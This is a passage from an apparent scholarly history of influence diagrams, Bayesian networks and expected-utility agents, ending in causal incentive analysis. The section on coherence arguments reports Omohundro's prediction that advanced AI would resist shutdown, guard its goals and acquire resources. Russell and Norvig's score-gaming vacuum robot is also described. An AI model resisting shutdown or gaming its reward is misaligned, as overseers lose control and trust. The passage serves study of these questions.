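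Trees keep one advantage in the many problems where some questions arise only after certain choices, because a tree can leave those questions off the other branches. If the manager must also decide whether to run the test, her diagram needs a fifth node for that choice, and Result needs an artificial third value, "no result", for when she does not run it.

### What one more arrow is worth

To find the value of information, the analyst adds an arrow into a decision and solves the diagram again. For the launch, she gets:

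| Arrows into Launch | Expected profit | Gain over no arrow |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 million | None |
| From Result | $1.24 million | $1.04 million |
| From Market | $2.00 million | $1.80 million |
| From both | $2.00 million | $1.80 million |

The arrow from Market changes the order of the operations. The manager now knows the market when she chooses, so the analyst removes Launch before Market, taking the best act in each market and then averaging. For any act $a$ and market $m$,

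$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_a u(a, m) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_m P(m)\,u(a, m),$$

because someone who may choose separately in each case can always choose the same act in all of them. For a single decision maker, the gain from a free arrow is therefore never negative.

The arrows' values cannot simply be summed, because each depends on what other information is available. If the manager already has the test result, learning the market for certain adds only $0.76 million. Howard's used-car example shows the same effect. When the buyer has the option of a guarantee, learning from a stranger who knows whether the car is a lemon is worth $28 to him, but only about $23 if he can also pay a mechanic to test it.

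The calculation also assumes that obtaining the information changes nothing else, but a test market, for example, might alert a competitor. Horvitz describes an article by David Matheson and James Matheson that extends the diagrams to cover such side effects.

The case is harder when the quantity depends on the decision. Suppose the manager has to choose a price, which will affect sales. She cannot learn her sales before choosing, because an arrow from Sales to Price would close a loop. Miller reported that this problem had made the SRI group rethink the value of information. They concluded that such a quantity has to be split into several, here "sales at $40" and "sales at $50". Neither depends on her choice, so a clairvoyant could tell her both.

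Suppose that revenue at $50 is equally likely to be $5.0 million or $2.0 million, and revenue at $40 is equally likely to be $4.0 million or $3.2 million. Without the clairvoyant she charges $40 and expects $3.6 million. The clairvoyant raises this to $4.1 million if high revenue at one price goes with high revenue at the other, and to $4.5 million if it goes with low revenue at the other. His information is worth $0.5 million in the first case and $0.9 million in the second, although the original diagram, with a single Sales node, would be identical in both. She cannot tell from sales records which case she is in, because she never observes the same market at both prices.

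### Relevance and cause

Step 1 of the solution turned the arrow between Market and Result around. If arrows between chance nodes meant causes, that step would turn a true statement into a false one, since the test result does not cause the market to be good. But both versions give the same joint distribution:

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Good market | 0.32 | 0.08 |
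| Bad market | 0.12 | 0.48 |

An arrow between chance nodes represents relevance, meaning that learning one quantity might change someone's probabilities for the other. Relevance is symmetric. It also depends on what a person knows, and Howard and Matheson pointed out that two quantities can be independent for one assessor and dependent for another. They called the order of conditioning "somewhat arbitrary" and said it need not correspond to any notion of cause. Howard evidently came to think the name "influence diagram" misled people, because he titled a 1990 chapter "From influence to relevance to knowledge".

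The two diagrams give the same probabilities for anything the manager could observe, but if both are read causally, they give different probabilities when she fixes the result herself. Suppose she bribes the research firm to report a favourable result whatever it finds. The chance of a good market is still 40%, but anyone who read the reversed diagram causally would expect the bribe to raise it to 73%.

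Reading the arrows as causal therefore requires an assumption that does not follow from the joint distribution. The assumption is that when someone sets one variable from outside, every other node keeps the same probabilities given the nodes that point to it, while the arrows into the set variable no longer apply. The diagram with the arrow from Market to Result meets this condition, but the reversed one does not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later built a formal theory on this idea.

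Arrows into or out of a decision node are less flexible. The manager chooses the node's value, so the node has no probabilities, and Bayes' rule can't be used to reverse an arrow out of it. An arrow from Price to Sales is a causal claim, because it describes what she expects to happen if she sets each price. Arrows into a decision follow the order of events, since she has to learn something before she can act on it. An ordinary influence diagram therefore represents causal effects only for the decision maker's own acts.

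This limits Howard and Matheson's claim that people "in all walks of life" can easily understand the diagrams. A sales director can see at a glance that profit depends on market share, but she is likely to read every arrow as a cause, and the drawing doesn't show which arrows are causal. For a one-time choice among the listed acts, the mistake is usually harmless because the calculation gives the same result. It becomes serious when she uses the diagram to judge an act that the analyst never included, such as the bribe.

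### Bayesian networks

Pearl developed a close relative of the influence diagram in a series of papers and a book published between 1982 and 1988. His Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, contain only chance nodes. For quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a network represents the joint distribution as

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{the nodes with arrows into } x_i).$$

Deleting Launch and Profit from the manager's diagram leaves a Bayesian network with one arrow, from Market to Result. She can use it to calculate how probable a good market is after a favourable result, but not to decide whether to launch. Expert systems, programs that reason from specialists' knowledge, used such networks for diagnosis.

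Belief networks and influence diagrams are similar enough to share algorithms. *A method for using belief networks as influence diagrams* notes that Shachter's method for influence diagrams also works on belief networks, and shows how to translate an influence diagram into a belief network. One way is to replace utility with the chance of winning a prize, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it. In the launch problem, a $5 million gain would win the prize for certain, a $3 million loss would never win it, and staying out would win it with probability 3/8, or 37.5%, whatever the result. Launching would win it with probability 73% after a favourable result and 14% after an unfavourable one. A program that can only calculate probabilities can therefore find the best act by comparing them.

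### Several decision makers

The original definition allowed for several people with different information, as long as they started from the same beliefs. In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to people with different aims. In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision node and value node belongs to one agent.

Witte and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma as an example. The diagram has a decision node and a value node for each player. Each decision has arrows into both value nodes, because each player's result depends on what both do. No arrow connects the decisions, because neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. When Raiffa analysed a repeated version of this game in 1950, he put probabilities on the opponent's play, which turns the opponent's decision into a chance node and leaves an ordinary one-person problem. Koller and Milch instead kept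 both players' choices as decision nodes.

When two players each have a decision box in the diagram, there may be no set of strategies that is best for both. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Information can also leave a decision maker worse off. Suppose the manager's company and a rival are both considering a market with room for one. A company that launches alone gains $5 million, each loses $3 million if both launch, and staying out pays nothing. If neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which the manager launches, the rival stays out, and she gains $5 million. Now suppose there is an arrow from the rival's decision to hers, meaning she sees the rival's choice before making her own, and the rival knows this. If the rival launches, she will stay out to avoid a loss, so the rival launches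 and she gets nothing. The rule that a free arrow never lowers expected utility holds only when nobody else adjusts to what the decision maker knows.

### Exact solutions and forgetting

A compact diagram can still be hard to solve. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every network as they get larger. Influence diagrams are at least as hard, because solving one can require the same calculation.

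Suppose a disease affects twenty yes-or-no symptoms that are otherwise independent. The diagram needs only 41 probabilities, but if a doctor sees all twenty symptoms before choosing a treatment, a complete policy has to cover more than a million combinations of symptoms. To treat one patient, she only needs to calculate the best treatment for that patient's symptoms. Working out whether the examination is worth its cost is harder, because that depends on what she would do after every possible set of findings.

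Sometimes the order of the decisions is also a choice. The same doctor might run a blood test or a urine test first, but in an ordinary influence diagram the analyst has to fix the order in advance. A later variant, the unconstrained influence diagram, leaves the order open, so solving it means searching through the possible orders as well as the acts.

No-forgetting makes the tables grow with every decision, because each new choice may depend on everything the decision maker has seen. The condition is also unrealistic for a large company, where the person who sets the advertising budget may never have read the test report. In 2001 Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson dropped it in their limited-memory influence diagrams, which contain only the information arrows that the analyst draws.

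Dropping the condition has two drawbacks. First, the decision maker can no longer use information she has forgotten. If the manager loses the test report before she decides about the launch, her expected profit falls by $1.04 million, the value of the report's arrow. Second, the analyst can no longer always solve the decisions one at a time from last to first. Suppose one manager chooses a product's design and another chooses its advertising without knowing the design. A sporty design with sporty advertising earns $10 million, an elegant design with elegant advertising earns $6 million, and a mismatch earns nothing. The best advertising depends on a design that the second manager has not seen, so the analyst has to consider both choices together.

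Lauritzen and Nilsson's method improves one decision rule at a time while holding the others fixed. If it starts from the elegant pair, it stops there, because changing either choice alone produces a mismatch. They identified conditions under which the method finds the best plan, but this example does not meet them. Denis Mauá, Cassio de Campos and Marco Zaffalon showed in 2012 that finding the best plan for limited-memory diagrams is NP-hard even when each variable has only a few values and the graph is simple enough to make exact probability calculations easy.

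## How artificial intelligence adopted the expected-utility agent

An influence diagram with a decision node describes a simple agent, since it records what someone knows, what she can do and what she wants. AI researchers later defined an intelligent machine in the same terms, but in the 1970s many of them had given up on probability. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988) point out in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* that AI and decision science have common roots. Von Neumann, for example, helped to found utility theory and develop the computer. The two fields came back together during an argument about expert systems.

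### Rules instead of probabilities

The earliest programs for medical diagnosis used Bayes' rule, and some did well. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, report that F. T. de Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain was right in over 90% of cases, while expert physicians averaged 65% to 80%. To keep the calculation manageable, the programmers assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that, given the disease, the findings were independent. With ten diseases and ten yes-or-no findings, these assumptions cut the number of probabilities required from over a million to 109. Critics doubted that the assumptions would hold in larger fields of medicine.

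MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used if-then rules instead. Its designers gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measured how strongly the evidence confirmed or disconfirmed the conclusion. When two rules with positive factors $a$ and $b$ supported the same conclusion, the program combined them into $a + b - ab$, so two factors of 0.7 gave 0.91. Nobody had to supply a prior, and programmers expected that they could add or remove one rule without changing the others.

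David Heckerman, a researcher at Stanford, later showed that this formula is Bayes' rule in disguise. If a positive certainty factor stands for $1 - 1/L$, where $L$ is a likelihood ratio, combining two factors means multiplying their ratios:

$$a + b - ab = 1 - (1-a)(1-b) = 1 - \frac{1}{L_1 L_2}.$$

That is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, so MYCIN still relied on the independence assumption that critics disliked in the Bayesian programs, though less visibly.

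MYCIN also had no explicit priors, so in effect it gave every infection the same one, although some diseases are thousands of times as common as others. A combined factor of 0.91, for example, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 11. If the infection had even odds beforehand, this evidence raises its probability to 92%, but if only one such patient in a thousand has it, the probability rises to only about 1%.

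Independent rules also cannot represent competing explanations. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of having a cold and a 10% chance of having an allergy attack, and sneezes exactly when at least one of them is present. Sneezing raises the probability of a cold to 53%. If a cat in the room raises the chance of an allergy attack to 90%, the probability of a cold falls to 11%. A rule that leads from sneezing to a cold cannot produce that fall, because its strength does not depend on whether a cat is present. Henrion and his co-authors used the phrase "myth of modularity" for the belief that programmers could keep uncertain rules separate.

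### The dispute of 1985

By the mid-1980s, probability had several rivals in AI, including fuzzy logic, which deals with vague terms such as "large", and the Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an expert assign support to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among them. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that AI needed none of them, because "probability is all that is needed". The same year, researchers who felt that probability was not being considered fairly started a conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Simon Parsons wrote in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* that most AI researchers at the time thought probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic problems.

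Anyone who accepted subjective probability could easily answer the objection about data, because an expert could supply the missing probabilities, as the clients of decision analysts did. The objection about computation was stronger. Belief networks weakened it by letting programmers record only the dependencies that mattered, but no one had yet shown that this worked in a large field.

### Pathfinder

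In 1983, researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began work on Pathfinder, which helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. It covers more than 60 diseases and over 100 features visible under a microscope. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) describe how the team tried most of the alternatives to probability before returning to it.

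Their first version used logical rules and annoyed its expert, Bharat Nathwani, with irrelevant questions. They rejected fuzzy logic when they found that specialists disagreed about the terms. One called a type of cell "rare" if a section held one to five, and another if it held one to ten. The experts solved this by agreeing on definitions, much as SRI's interviewers had done with the clairvoyant test. The team then built a version on Dempster–Shafer theory, which satisfied Nathwani. When they secretly replaced the theory with Bayes' rule, he exclaimed after a few cases, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

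Heckerman (2013) then formally compared the methods on 24 difficult cases in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988. Nathwani gave his own probabilities for each case from the same observations the program received, and these served as the standard. The simple Bayesian method reached the standard diagnosis in 17 cases and the Dempster–Shafer version in 12. A third method, closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors, also reached it in 17, though Nathwani gave its probabilities a lower rating. The experiment is good evidence against one version of Dempster–Shafer, which its designers called naive, but much weaker evidence against certainty factors.

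The simple method still treated the features as independent. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared it with a new version that used a belief network. They measured errors in micromorts, Howard's unit for a one-in-a-million chance of death. To judge how bad each misdiagnosis would be, Nathwani imagined having the disease himself and stated what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to escape the situation and be healthy.

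| | Independent features | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the standard diagnosis, out of 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Nathwani's average rating, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Average loss per case | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the network was worth over $6,000 a case to a patient with his preferences. It took about 40 more hours to build than the simpler version. At the $400 an hour that Heckerman and Nathwani assumed, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. The network needed 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani had to assess only 13,736, fewer than for the simpler version, and the software derived the rest. Representing dependence helped even when a patient's features were unrelated. Nathwani gave better probabilities for a cell's colour once he could state them separately for each type of cell, instead of averaging over the types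 in his head.

These results are weaker evidence about patients. The same expert supplied the program's probabilities, the losses assigned to errors and the standard for judging its answers, so the study measured how well the program reproduced his judgment. The loss figures depend on a handful of cases, and the difference between the versions had a significance level of 0.08. Heckerman and Nathwani claimed "strong evidence" that the network was at least as accurate as its expert, but 53 cases with three disagreements cannot establish that. The results do show that a program could use probabilities to handle a large, realistic field, which many AI researchers had doubted.

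Pathfinder also used the value of information to suggest what the pathologist should look at next. Comparing every possible sequence of observations would have taken too long, so the program calculated each feature's value as if the pathologist would diagnose immediately after seeing it. This shortcut can miss two features that are decisive together but useless separately. Nathwani was still almost always impressed by the questions it produced.

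The designers did not let the program recommend a diagnosis, because the best one depends on the patient's utilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and a 90% chance of mononucleosis, a benign infection. A patient who thinks missing the cancer is ten times as bad as needless chemotherapy should accept treatment when the chance of cancer exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. For a patient who thinks it five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. At 10%, the first patient should start treatment and the second should wait. The designers did let the program suggest what to observe, because those suggestions hardly changed with the utilities.

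### From adviser to agent

Researchers disagree about how much of this change came from Howard and Matheson's diagrams. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, credits them with a substantial impact on AI, some of it indirect. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, considers their influence on automated reasoning "only mild", because the original version lacked efficient methods of inference and a formal account of independence. He says researchers concentrated on belief networks instead.

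Both assessments are reasonable, but for different problems. A program that calculates the probability of a disease needs only chance nodes, but a robot also has to choose what to do. Planning researchers already had Howard's work on Markov decision processes, but listing every situation a robot might face was as impractical as drawing every path of a large decision tree. Most acts directly change only a few features of a situation, and Boutilier and others used graphs to exploit this. Haddawy's *Introduction to This Special Issue* (1999) describes a surge of interest in Bayesian decision theory among AI researchers over the previous five years.

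Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made the result standard with their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the most widely used in the field. They define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and any knowledge it started with. In later chapters, they express this as maximising expected utility and present influence diagrams under the name "decision networks".

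This definition keeps the decision analysts' formula but changes whose utilities go into it. An analyst's client supplies her own utilities and can reject advice she dislikes, whereas a machine acts on a measure that its designer chose, perhaps badly. In an example from the book, a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects can raise its score by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig call designing machines around a fixed objective the "standard model" and argue that a machine should instead be uncertain about what people want.

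### The cost of thinking

A program that spends an hour finding the best treatment may find it too late to help the patient. Eric Horvitz, a medical student and computer scientist, argued in a 1987 paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, that the program should account for the resources its own computation uses. Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Both theories value a computation the way Raiffa and Schlaifer valued an experiment, but subtract the loss from delay instead of the expense of the experiment.

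Suppose an emergency program's current best treatment gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery. Another minute of calculation has a 20% chance of revealing a treatment that is 15 percentage points better, so it adds 3 points on average. The program should keep calculating if a minute's delay lowers the patient's chance of recovery by 1 point, but should stop and recommend the current treatment if the delay lowers it by 5.

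Estimating the value of a calculation is itself a calculation, which threatens the same regress that Raiffa and Schlaifer had met. Russell and Wefald used a cheap estimate that considers one step at a time, a shortcut like Pathfinder's. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the whole program instead of each act. For a given machine $M$, set of environments and utility, the best program is

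$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell} V(\ell, M),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of running $\ell$ on $M$. The designer can do the comparison in advance, so the machine avoids the regress. The best program may not calculate any expected utilities. For a robot that must dodge falling objects, it could be a short list of reflexes. A system can therefore be an excellent choice by the standard of expected utility without having beliefs or utilities stored anywhere inside it.

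### From advice to prediction

Heckerman and colleagues defended expected utility with the money-pump argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with, but less money. They used this argument to persuade doctors to accept help from a program. Writers on the risks of AI later used the same argument to predict how advanced machines would behave.

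Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine able to modify itself would try to remove inconsistencies in its preferences because they waste resources, and would come to represent its goals as a utility function. He predicted that it would also protect that function from change, resist being switched off and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve almost any goal. He called these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them. Even a machine built only to play chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not win any more games.

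Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in essays such as *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*. In one example, a hospital has to divide a fixed budget among ways of saving lives. If it funds a programme that costs $500,000 per life saved and turns down another that costs $100,000 per life, it could save more people by moving money from the first to the second. The hospital can avoid this waste only if it puts a consistent price on a life.

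He generalises from such cases to machines. If an agent's choices are incoherent, some set of choices leaves it worse off by its own standards. Strong optimisation, by engineers or by the agent itself, will tend to remove such losses. He infers that a sufficiently capable agent will look to humans as if it were maximising expected utility, because it will already have corrected any departure they could spot.

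This turns a normative theory into a descriptive one. A person who is shown that her preferences can lose her money has a reason to change them, but whether a machine's preferences will change depends on what its developers reward and whether anyone offers it the losing trades.

### Does everything maximise something?

The most damaging reply is that looking like a utility maximiser rules nothing out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this case in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018). Take any machine that follows a fixed rule for how to act after each possible history. Then define a utility over complete histories $h$:

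$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every act in } h \text{ follows the rule,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Following the rule has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, so a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser. So is a person who keeps paying to repeat a cycle of exchanges, if she values the exchanging. Savage used the same freedom to choose how outcomes are described when he redescribed a swimsuit as an afternoon's swimming, which saved his third postulate from a counterexample.

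Predicting a machine's behaviour from the axioms requires limiting what can count as an outcome. If the machine's preferences depend only on how much money it ends up with, then paying to return to where it started is a mistake, and coherence rules it out. But the axioms do not imply that its preferences depend on money, or on any lasting state of the world. That premise has to come from somewhere else, and the argument about risk rests mostly on it.

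Yudkowsky's side can reasonably reply that companies train machines to get results such as working software or higher profits, and that a machine that wastes effort will get fewer of them. Training therefore plausibly favours coherence about those results, but this is a claim that experiments could refute, not a consequence of a theorem. Omohundro's conclusions may hold without full coherence, because a machine that pursues a distant result fairly consistently already has a reason to stay switched on.

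In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the argument. An agent that cannot rank every pair of options violates the axioms but need not lose anything. The person with job offers in Chicago and Paris, for example, prefers neither, even if Chicago pays $100 more. She might swap the higher Chicago offer for Paris, then swap Paris for the original Chicago offer, and end up $100 worse off. She can prevent this and still leave her preferences incomplete if she remembers what she has given up and never accepts an option worse than one of those.

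### Language models beside the ideal

With modern language models, researchers can test how close a capable system comes to the ideal of an expected-utility agent. Nobody programmed these models with priors or utilities, so any coherence they have must come from training.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave open models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, a series of tosses of a biased coin and measured the probabilities the models assigned to the next toss. They report that the models often started with a bias, usually towards heads, but then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's terms, a model might start with a prior worth 7 heads in 10 tosses. After 5 heads in 20 real tosses, it would put the chance of heads at 12/30, or 40%, and after 50 in 200 at 57/210, or 27%. The prior makes the early estimates too high,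 and further tosses gradually bring them closer to the observed rate of 25%.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that language models did much worse on a task closer to what people use them for. A model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, learns which flight the traveller wanted, and repeats this with new flights over five rounds. The traveller has fixed preferences about price, stops, duration and departure time, so a program can calculate the correct posterior after each choice. That program reached about 81% accuracy by the last round, compared with 33% for guessing. The models, which included Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, were far less accurate, and most improved little after the first round.

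The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, apparently because the program's guesses show how uncertain one should be at each stage. The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and to online shopping. The failure therefore seems to come from what the models had learned rather than from a fixed limit of their design. However, the task is as artificial as Edwards's poker-chip experiments, because the simulated travellers' preferences never change.

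For preferences, the best-known study is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities. They repeatedly asked models, including GPT-4o and others from 2024, which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing on a list of 500. They fitted an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ to each outcome, so that the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ was

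$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Normal distribution. Larger models fitted this formula better. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. The utilities of gambles also came closer to the average of their prizes' utilities as models grew. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

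Critics questioned whether such numbers measure values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' stated preferences shifted with small changes in how a question was presented. They used Mazeika's exchange rates as a case study and reported that the results changed when a model could say it was indifferent, which the original questions did not allow. A forced choice can make a slight tendency look like a firm ranking, which the fitted curve then converts into an exchange rate between lives. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that people's preferences similarly depended on the question.

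The low rate of cycles is harder to dismiss as an artefact of wording, which would not obviously produce consistent rankings across hundreds of outcomes. But it only weakly supports Yudkowsky's prediction. The models lost nothing by answering inconsistently, so pressure to avoid exploitation does not explain their consistency. They may have learned it from the human writing they were trained on. A more direct test would give a model a budget and a long task, offer it trades that only an incoherent agent would accept, and measure how much it loses.

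## Causal influence diagrams: reading an agent's incentives from a graph

Nobody chose the preferences that researchers try to infer from a language model's answers, but designers who train a system on an explicit objective know what they are rewarding. They may still not foresee the best way to achieve it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proposed working this out from an influence diagram in which every arrow represents cause and effect. Decision analysts had used influence diagrams to find a client's best act, while Everitt's group, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used them to model a trained agent and its surroundings and find out what the agent would gain by observing or controlling.

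*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the method its standard form. Researchers still use these diagrams as a formal language, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

One of the 2021 examples is a system that recommends posts to a user. Its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to match the posts to her interests, but not to change her opinions so that she clicks more.

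| Node | Kind | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Chance | None |
| Model of opinions | Chance | Original opinions |
| Posts | Decision | Model of opinions |
| Influenced opinions | Chance | Original opinions, Posts |
| Clicks | Utility | Posts, Influenced opinions |

### Functions, noise and interventions

The graph shows only which variables affect which. A structural causal influence model adds a function for every node $V$ except the decision, and a noise variable $\varepsilon_V$ for every node:

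$$V = f_V(\mathrm{pa}_V, \varepsilon_V),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_V$ stands for the values of the nodes with arrows into $V$. The noise variables are independent of one another and contain all the randomness in the model. The decision $D$ has no function until someone supplies a policy $\pi$, which chooses $D$ from the observations, meaning the nodes with arrows into $D$. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises $E_\pi[U]$, where $U$ is the sum of the utility nodes.

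Take a user with moderate opinions, and suppose that the recommender can show her neutral or polarising posts. Half of such users are susceptible, which is the noise in this example. Polarising posts make a susceptible user's opinions extreme and leave other users' opinions alone. With invented numbers, the clicks per session are:

| | User stays moderate | User becomes extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 8 | 8 |
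| Polarising posts | 6 | 12 |

Neutral posts get 8 clicks and polarising posts get $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 12 = 9$ on average, so the optimal policy shows polarising posts.

An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The manager who bribed the research firm intervened on her test result in this sense. We write $W_x$ for the value that another variable $W$ takes under the intervention. Because the noise stays the same, we can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions, such as what this user would have thought if she had seen other posts. We cannot answer such questions with an ordinary influence diagram, because its arrows between chance nodes need only represent relevance.

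### Value of information

Value of information means the same as in an ordinary influence diagram. A variable $X$ has it if adding an arrow from $X$ to $D$ raises the best achievable expected utility:

$$\max_\pi E_\pi[U] \text{ with } X \to D \;>\; \max_\pi E_\pi[U] \text{ without it.}$$

As before, $X$ cannot be downstream of the decision. The graphical test needs no numbers, only a rule for when information can pass along a path. The rule depends on the shape of the path at each middle node $B$:

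| Shape | The path is open at $B$ when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, $A \to B \to C$ | $B$ is unknown | A school affects grades through the education it provides |
| Fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$ | $B$ is unknown | Two test markets both depend on the state of the market |
| Collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$ | $B$, or something downstream of it, is known | Once someone sneezes, signs of an allergy make a cold less likely |

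A set of known variables d-separates $X$ from $Y$, written $X \perp Y$, if it closes every path between them. Let $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ be the agent's observations, and let $U^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of the decision. After adding the arrow from $X$ to $D$, the analyst checks whether

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

If so, $X$ has no value of information. Once the agent has its other observations, $X$ gives no further evidence about any utility that the decision can affect. Learning $X$ therefore doesn't change any act's expected utility, so the best act stays the same.

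Everitt and colleagues' other main example is a system that predicts applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects her education, and her education affects her grade, while gender affects none of these. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction, and arrows run to it from the actual grade and the predicted one.

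To test gender, the analyst treats the school and the prediction as known. The only arrow from gender leads to the prediction, and two paths continue from there to accuracy. The first goes straight to accuracy and is closed because the prediction is a known middle node in a chain. The second goes back to the school, then through education and grade to accuracy. The prediction is a known collider on this path, which leaves it open at that point, but the school is a known fork and closes it. Gender is therefore what Everitt and colleagues call a nonrequisite observation. The school is requisite because its path through education and grade to accuracy stays open.

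The analyst then deletes the arrows from all nonrequisite observations to the decision. The resulting graph, called the minimal reduction, always allows a policy as good as any in the original graph. For example, if an optimal policy uses gender, the analyst can replace it with one that treats each applicant as a woman from the applicant's own school. The new policy is just as accurate, because once the school is known, gender gives no further information about the grade.

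In an invented example, two racial groups are equally large, and 80% of group A but 30% of group B attend a well-funded school. Of that school's students, 70% get high grades at university, compared with 40% of other students. A system that is given each student's school predicts high grades for students from the well-funded school and low grades for everyone else, and is right 65.5% of the time. Without that information, its best policy is to predict high grades for everyone, which is right 56.5% of the time. Knowing the school therefore improves accuracy by nine percentage points, while knowing gender doesn't improve it at all.

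### Response incentives

Race also has no value of information in this example, because the school already contains everything race could reveal about the grade. The predictions still depend on race, since race affects the school. To capture this, Everitt and colleagues defined a response incentive. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some intervention $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise,

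$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

$X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The graph allows one exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from $X$ to the decision. An intervention on $X$ can only affect the decision along such a path. If every such path passes through a nonrequisite observation, an optimal policy need not depend on those observations, and so need not depend on $X$.

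The minimal reduction keeps the path from race through school to prediction but removes the arrow from gender. The graph therefore allows a response incentive for race but not for gender.

The percentages above are compatible with anywhere from 50% to 90% of applicants getting a different prediction if their race were different, depending on which students would change schools. A structural function determines the exact share. Suppose each student has a noise value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and attends the well-funded school if that value is below 0.8 in group A or below 0.3 in group B. Changing race then changes the school, and the prediction, for the half of students whose values lie between 0.3 and 0.8.

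Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's race or gender would not change the probability of any decision about them. By their graphical test, unfairness is possible whenever the attribute is upstream of the decision, as both race and gender are here. Everitt and colleagues proved that *all* optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. In this example, a badly trained predictor might treat men and women differently, but it would gain nothing by doing so. A predictor that avoids responding to race, however, loses accuracy.

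The university can remove the response incentive by hiding the school from the system, which lowers its accuracy by nine points. But race then has value of information, because a system that knew only an applicant's race would be right 57.5% of the time instead of 56.5%. If another input reveals race, the system has a reason to use that input.

Not everyone would call the original predictor unfair, since it may be reasonable to consider the school. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) suggests combining the two tests, so that a decision problem creates an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The grade predictor would pass, because race has no value of information when the system can see the school.

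The 2019 paper supports this use of value of information with the case of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. One university might consider an applicant's choice of department in order to fill its places, and another in order to admit fewer women. The path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university's objective gives it a reason to infer gender. This is a good way to detect the use of a proxy, but it is less convincing as a complete test of fairness, because a predictor that passes on the effects of unequal schooling also satisfies the combined rule.

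### Value of control

Value of control concerns what an agent would gain by setting a variable itself. In symbols, $X$ has it if

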